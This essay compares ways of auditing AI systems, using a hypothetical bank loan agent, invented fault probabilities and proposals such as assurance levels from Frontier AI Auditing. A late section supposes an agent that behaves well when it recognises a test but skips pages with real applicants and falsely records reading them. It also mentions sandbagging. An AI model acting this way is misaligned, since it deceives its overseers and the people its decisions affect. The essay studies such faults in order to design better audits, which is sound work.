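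*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed proposal for assessing the companies that build the most capable models. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), it appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, is the lead author. Several of the other 47 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or AIUC, which could gain business if companies adopted the proposal. Its requirements overlap with those of Desai, who runs a competing kind of firm, and together they suggest that a rigorous assessor must:

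- look for the faults that matter most;
- use valid tests;
- have enough access to find those faults;
- be free to report bad news;
- say what the assessment did not examine.

The first requirement is hard to meet because auditors can easily drift towards whatever is easiest to examine. A company might submit its safest system while its staff use a riskier version. An auditor at the bank might examine the loan agent that customers use online and never learn that branch employees use another copy with no limit on loan size. Readers of the audit report would then misjudge the bank's risk, even if every sentence in the report were true.

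To keep tests valid, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures and write down before testing what would count as a failure. The company should promise not to look at the auditor's private tests or train a model on them. Auditors should also confirm that the system they test is the one in use, since a new setting or an extra tool can change how the same model behaves.

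The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. A researcher with a customer account can study the agent's decisions but cannot find out whether managers waived the sign-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators require auditors to list the documents they asked for and did not get. The list would take almost no effort to produce and would show readers where to be suspicious.

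Auditors most need the freedom to report bad news when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope after seeing it. Even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope for next year's contract, so *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend directly on the client. But the six companies in the White House accord are about to hire their own auditors.

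### A small model of missed faults

A little arithmetic shows why the choice of checks matters so much. All the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose two accountants look for the double payment. One reads the bank's payment procedures, the other samples a few payments, and each has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the checks are independent, the chance that both miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

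0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Now replace one of them with an engineer whose hazard analysis would find the fault 80% of the time:

0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

The bank would need 17 checks of the weaker kind to do better than that.

The result changes again if an accountant leads the work and defines it as a review of procedures. If the engineer's analysis falls outside the scope and a second procedural check takes its place, the chance of missing the fault returns to 81%. The same happens if the engineer joins the team but may only read documents, and so has no better chance than an accountant. The report could truthfully list an engineer among its contributors. If half of all lead accountants would include the full analysis, a bank that picks one at random faces a chance of:

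0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 81% ≈ 50%

Multiplying the checks' chances of failure is valid only if they fail independently, and they often don't. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) notes that people who analyse such techniques often ignore the dependencies between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the classic evidence from software, a study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson of 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs did not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in theory that this would happen because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

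Two checks can also miss the same fault because both rely on the same wrong definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose makers calculated seven published counts with two programs that used different languages and data structures. The results agreed, but three of the counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the source's status codes. When the makers corrected the definitions from the documentation, they misread two more codes, and their new checks missed those errors too.

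The bank could make the same kind of mistake. If the accountant and the engineer both count a payment only when it appears in the agent's own log, neither will notice a second payment that the agent did not record. If each would find a fault 80% of the time and their checks were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If half of each one's misses came from a mistaken definition they share, both would miss it about 11% of the time.

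Different methods can, however, do better than independence, as Littlewood and Miller showed in theory. Suppose half of the bank's faults concern procedures and half concern the way components interact. An accountant finds 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and an engineer does the reverse:

| Team | Procedural faults missed | Interaction faults missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
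| Two accountants | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| Two engineers | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| One of each | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Each person finds half of all faults, so any pair would miss 25% if their misses were independent. The mixed pair does much better because each person tends to find what the other misses. This is the best argument for involving several occupations, but it assumes that each person is allowed to use their own methods.

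Readers learn of a fault only if the auditor who finds it also reports it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the chance of this as the product of three probabilities: that the fault leaves a record the auditor can examine, that the auditor notices it, and that the auditor reports it. The model assumes that the chance of reporting a fault rises from 60% to 90% and then 100% as the auditor becomes more independent. The accountant and the engineer together find the double payment 82% of the time, so the chance that the bank's customers hear of it would be 49% at the lowest grade of independence and 74% at the next.

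The model omits false alarms, as the paper acknowledges. An auditor who reported every payment as a possible double payment would score 100% but be useless. A fair comparison of occupations would therefore also count how often each reports a fault that isn't there.

### Accountants lead and hire specialists

This arrangement is subordination in Abbott's sense. One advantage is that a single firm signs the result, so buyers know whom to blame. Homewood and colleagues note that the largest accountancy firms routinely hire experts as subcontractors, which could spare an AI company from negotiating a separate contract with each specialist. They are less sure that these firms would want to review frontier AI companies, because the work may be small next to the firms' other business and could damage their reputation.

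Terzis and colleagues sketched three futures for audits of algorithms, without claiming to forecast any of them. In the one closest to this arrangement, the Big Four absorb the start-ups that test models, and they negotiate the benchmarks with their clients, leaving little room for researchers or civil society. Auditors have shaped rules in their favour before. Founders of the firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped to write a British railway law of 1868, which required a form of accounting in which their firms specialised.

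As in the model, the weakness is that the lead may leave out the better check or use it poorly. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a subcontractor's negative opinion would always appear in the final report, since the subcontractor wants to be hired again. Lead auditors already struggle to supervise colleagues abroad who audit parts of a multinational company, even when those colleagues do familiar work under the same brand name. Supervising a test of an algorithm is harder, because the lead may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

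The EU's Digital Services Act also lets auditors leave out what they could not audit, if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues feared in 2024 that auditors would use this to avoid the questions that are hardest to standardise. EY's refusal to give an opinion on YouTube's algorithmic systems suggests they were right to worry. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed was also suspicious of the Act's requirements, and asked, "Are they trying to hand off a market to the Big 4?"

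At the bank, an accountant would very likely find the lapsed sign-off. Finding several of the other faults would depend on which specialists the accountant hired and whether they could publish their own conclusions. A rule that specialists' findings go into the report unedited would remove much of the risk that those faults go unreported, with little downside.

### Engineering bodies certify

Under this arrangement, a body like the TÜV organisations would examine an AI system and certify it before use. The strongest argument for this comes from cars, where engineers test both the individual parts and the whole vehicle, so they can catch parts that are safe separately but dangerous together. Groves and colleagues give the example of Volvo, where an engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959. The company gave up its patent rights and ran crash tests to demonstrate the benefit. Other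 manufacturers adopted the belt, and laws followed.

But Volvo's engineers worked for the manufacturer, so the case is better evidence for publishing test results than for giving certification to a particular body. Groves and colleagues pair it with Volkswagen's emissions scandal to warn that a company can use its own assurance to hide misconduct.

Certification also needs a design that stays fixed long enough to certify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when these change significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be. If the bank updated its agent every month and a new review took six weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate under strict rules. Looser rules would avoid this, but the certificate could then describe an earlier version of the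 agent.

Some interviewees also distrusted standards that require only that a process exist. One said a company could comply with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, by doing very little or an enormous amount, and added, "I could build a Walmart between the two". An engineering standard that required a hazard analysis without specifying how thorough it must be would have the same problem.

An engineering body would probably find the double payment and could well find the sign-off problem. It could certify the payment system with some confidence because that software changes less often than the model. It would have little reason to call applicants who were refused.

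### Technical evaluators take frontier models

Another possibility is to divide the work by type of system, so that organisations like METR examine frontier models and other occupations examine companies that use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* shows what evaluators could do with more access. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can find | What they may still miss |
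|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas nobody sampled |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion unknown to the auditors |

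An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year, according to guesses in the paper. Only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year and that the two highest levels might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

An "external auditor" could therefore be someone who tests one model for three weeks and takes most of the company's statements on trust, or someone who stays for years and is allowed to examine anything. A buyer may learn more from the assurance level (AAL) than from the auditor's occupation. An excellent evaluator with AAL-1 access will miss an undisclosed system that an ordinary one with AAL-3 access would probably find.

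The best case for evaluators is that they can reproduce a company's own tests and notice when a good score comes from a poor test. Terzis and colleagues describe a favourable future in which universities and non-profits set the methods and do not depend financially on the companies they audit. Their fees would go to other non-profits in the field. This would do much to protect auditors' freedom to report bad news, but someone would still have to pay their salaries.

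Evaluators also have their own idea of which faults matter. Terzis and colleagues contrast a commercial tool that tests for qualities such as fairness and privacy with METR's early tests of whether an AI could obtain money and copy itself. If one group controlled the work, its priorities could become the definition of safety. Homewood and colleagues add that evaluation firms have little spare capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists law, accountancy and security firms as possible auditors, and does not propose giving evaluators a monopoly.

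Skill at evaluating models may not transfer to the agents that companies build on them. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the evaluation methods for agents and for earlier generative models were "80% non-overlapping". Evaluators who examined only the model inside the loan agent might learn how easily it obeys hidden instructions, but they would not see the bank's sign-off or its refusal letters.

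### Anyone may audit

There are several reasons to leave the market open. The journalists who forced changes at Facebook held no audit licence. Some interviewees told Groves and colleagues that experienced people would gain little from a certificate, so a certificate might come to mark its holder as a beginner. One person who works on certification said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to know which ones imply real ability. A licence based on today's methods could also exclude people who invent better methods.

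The main weakness appears when the client chooses which result to publish. Suppose a company hires five independent auditors, each with an invented 80% chance of finding a serious fault. The chance that all five miss it is tiny:

0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

But the chance that at least one of them misses it, and so gives the company a clean report, is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The same five audits are either very strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on whether the company has to publish all of them. A company could save money by asking in advance how strict each auditor's benchmarks are, and Terzis and colleagues expect some platforms to choose auditors that way.

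In another of their futures, start-ups overtake the Big Four and offer clients a choice of methods. These firms would not necessarily be more independent than the Big Four, because they would have to satisfy investors as well as clients. Requiring companies to announce each audit in a public register before it began would help more than a rule about the auditor's training.

### Each specialist signs a claim

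The remaining option is to divide the work by claim, with a qualified specialist signing each part and one party answerable for the scope. At the bank, the parts might be:

| Claim | Who signs |
|---|---|
| An employee approved every large loan before payment | Accountant |
| The bank cannot pay the same loan twice | Engineer |
| The published gap in approval rates is accurate | Data scientist |
| A skilled team failed to control the agent through a document | Security tester |
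| The refusal letters meet the bank's legal duties | Lawyer |
| At most 3% of unappealed refusals were wrong | Social scientist |

This matches the views of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed, who preferred a team of specialists to generalists with a little knowledge of everything. One said the skills needed depend on "what kind of claims you're trying to verify". Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, with separate certificates for separate kinds of work. One interviewee suggested tracks for technical testing, risk management and law. The model is privacy work, where people can earn a general certificate and later add one in healthcare. A buyer could then check that the person signing a claim had qualified in its subject.

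*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar, with a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still contribute in limited roles, so a researcher with an unusual skill could take part even if no certificate covered it.

Neither proposal names a speciality in studying the people an AI system affects, although Groves and colleagues say that social science can fill gaps in technical work. If certification followed these lists exactly, nobody would have a recognised qualification to sign the last claim in the table. People also disagree about who should run such a scheme, and many of the interviewees thought their own organisation was best placed.

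Splitting the work risks leaving a fault between two claims, where nobody feels responsible for it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that 65.5% of documents on auditing whole AI systems describe joint audits, with an average of three auditor roles, and that responsibility is often ambiguous. Homewood and colleagues warn of the same problem whether a company hires each firm separately, a consortium, or one firm that subcontracts to the rest.

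A lead auditor who is responsible for the whole scope, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, reduces that risk but brings back the danger that one person's training will determine what everyone looks for. To limit this danger, each specialist could list the risks separately before the team meets, since the greenhouse-gas experiments found no benefit from listing them together. The lead could then publish every risk the team left out and why. Because specialists sign their own conclusions, the lead could not quietly soften them.

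The team would still have to talk later. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* quotes a study of AI in radiology that called for a radiologist and a data scientist to sit together for hours and read every case in which the AI had failed. A loan officer and a data scientist could do the same with loan applications the bank wrongly refused. The officer would recognise a misread payslip, and the data scientist could find out how often the agent makes that mistake.

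Six specialists would be expensive for a small lender. It could start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, as long as it told readers which claims nobody had checked.

### A seventh fault

Suppose the loan agent has one more fault. It reads every page of an applicant's documents when it recognises a test, but with real applicants it sometimes skips pages and records that it has read them all. This fault is invented, but recent models do often recognise tests.

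No occupation would clearly be responsible for looking for this. An accountant could confirm that the bank had tested the agent and that somebody had reviewed the results. An engineer doing a hazard analysis would consider what happens if the bank's information about the agent is wrong, but somebody else would have to establish whether it was. A security tester normally looks for outsiders who attack the agent. Data scientists and social scientists worry about whether test results represent real use, so either might look for it if the bank had asked them to examine more than approval rates and refusals.

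The fault also undermines the other checks. Suppose two tests would each catch the skipped pages 80% of the time if the agent did not know about them. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that it recognises both tests together and behaves perfectly. The chance of missing the fault is then:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.04 ≈ 81%

That is no better than the two weak checks at the start. Adding more tests could never bring the figure below 80% if the agent recognises them along with the others.

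A check that does not rely on testing would help much more. The bank's document server could record which pages the agent opens, in a log that the agent cannot edit, and an auditor could compare that log with the agent's own account of several hundred real applications. If this comparison found the fault 80% of the time, the chance of missing it would fall to about 16%. The comparison requires no special knowledge of AI, and an accountant might think of it first because it resembles confirming a payment with an outside company.

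Auditors may need to examine the model's internal workings to find faults that leave no such record. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects them to start doing this at AAL-2, where they look for sandbagging, a related problem in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. A bank that rents its model from a developer cannot examine the model this way and would have to rely on whoever audits the developer.

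In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting safety evaluations against deception. The highest AALs mainly guard against companies that try to deceive their auditors. Everyone at the bank may be honest, so stricter rules against fraud would not help find the fault.

In a split audit, the seventh fault falls under none of the six claims in the table, but the engineer's and the security tester's conclusions both depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. The lead auditor should therefore list the assumptions that several claims share and assign someone to check each one. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* draws a similar rule from the satellite catalogue, where each shared definition had to be checked against the original source.

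The table below compares the five arrangements. Nobody has tried all five on the same system, so the entries are judgements based on how each occupation usually works.

| Arrangement | Would probably find | Might find with a broad scope | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants lead | Lapsed sign-off | Double payment, unequal approvals, hidden instruction, missing reasons | Unappealed wrong refusals, better behaviour under test |
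| Engineering bodies certify | Double payment, lapsed sign-off | Hidden instruction, better behaviour under test | Unequal approvals, missing reasons, unappealed wrong refusals |
| Technical evaluators take frontier models | Hidden instruction | Better behaviour under test, unequal approvals | Lapsed sign-off, double payment, missing reasons, unappealed wrong refusals |
| Anyone may audit | Whatever the chosen auditor knows how to find | Faults that other auditors or journalists pursue | Whatever the client prefers not to ask about |
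| Each specialist signs a claim | The first six faults | Better behaviour under test | Faults that fall between claims |

The split by claim does best here partly because the example includes one fault that each occupation is well suited to find. If all seven faults were in the payment software, two good engineers would probably find more of them than the team of six, and would cost less.
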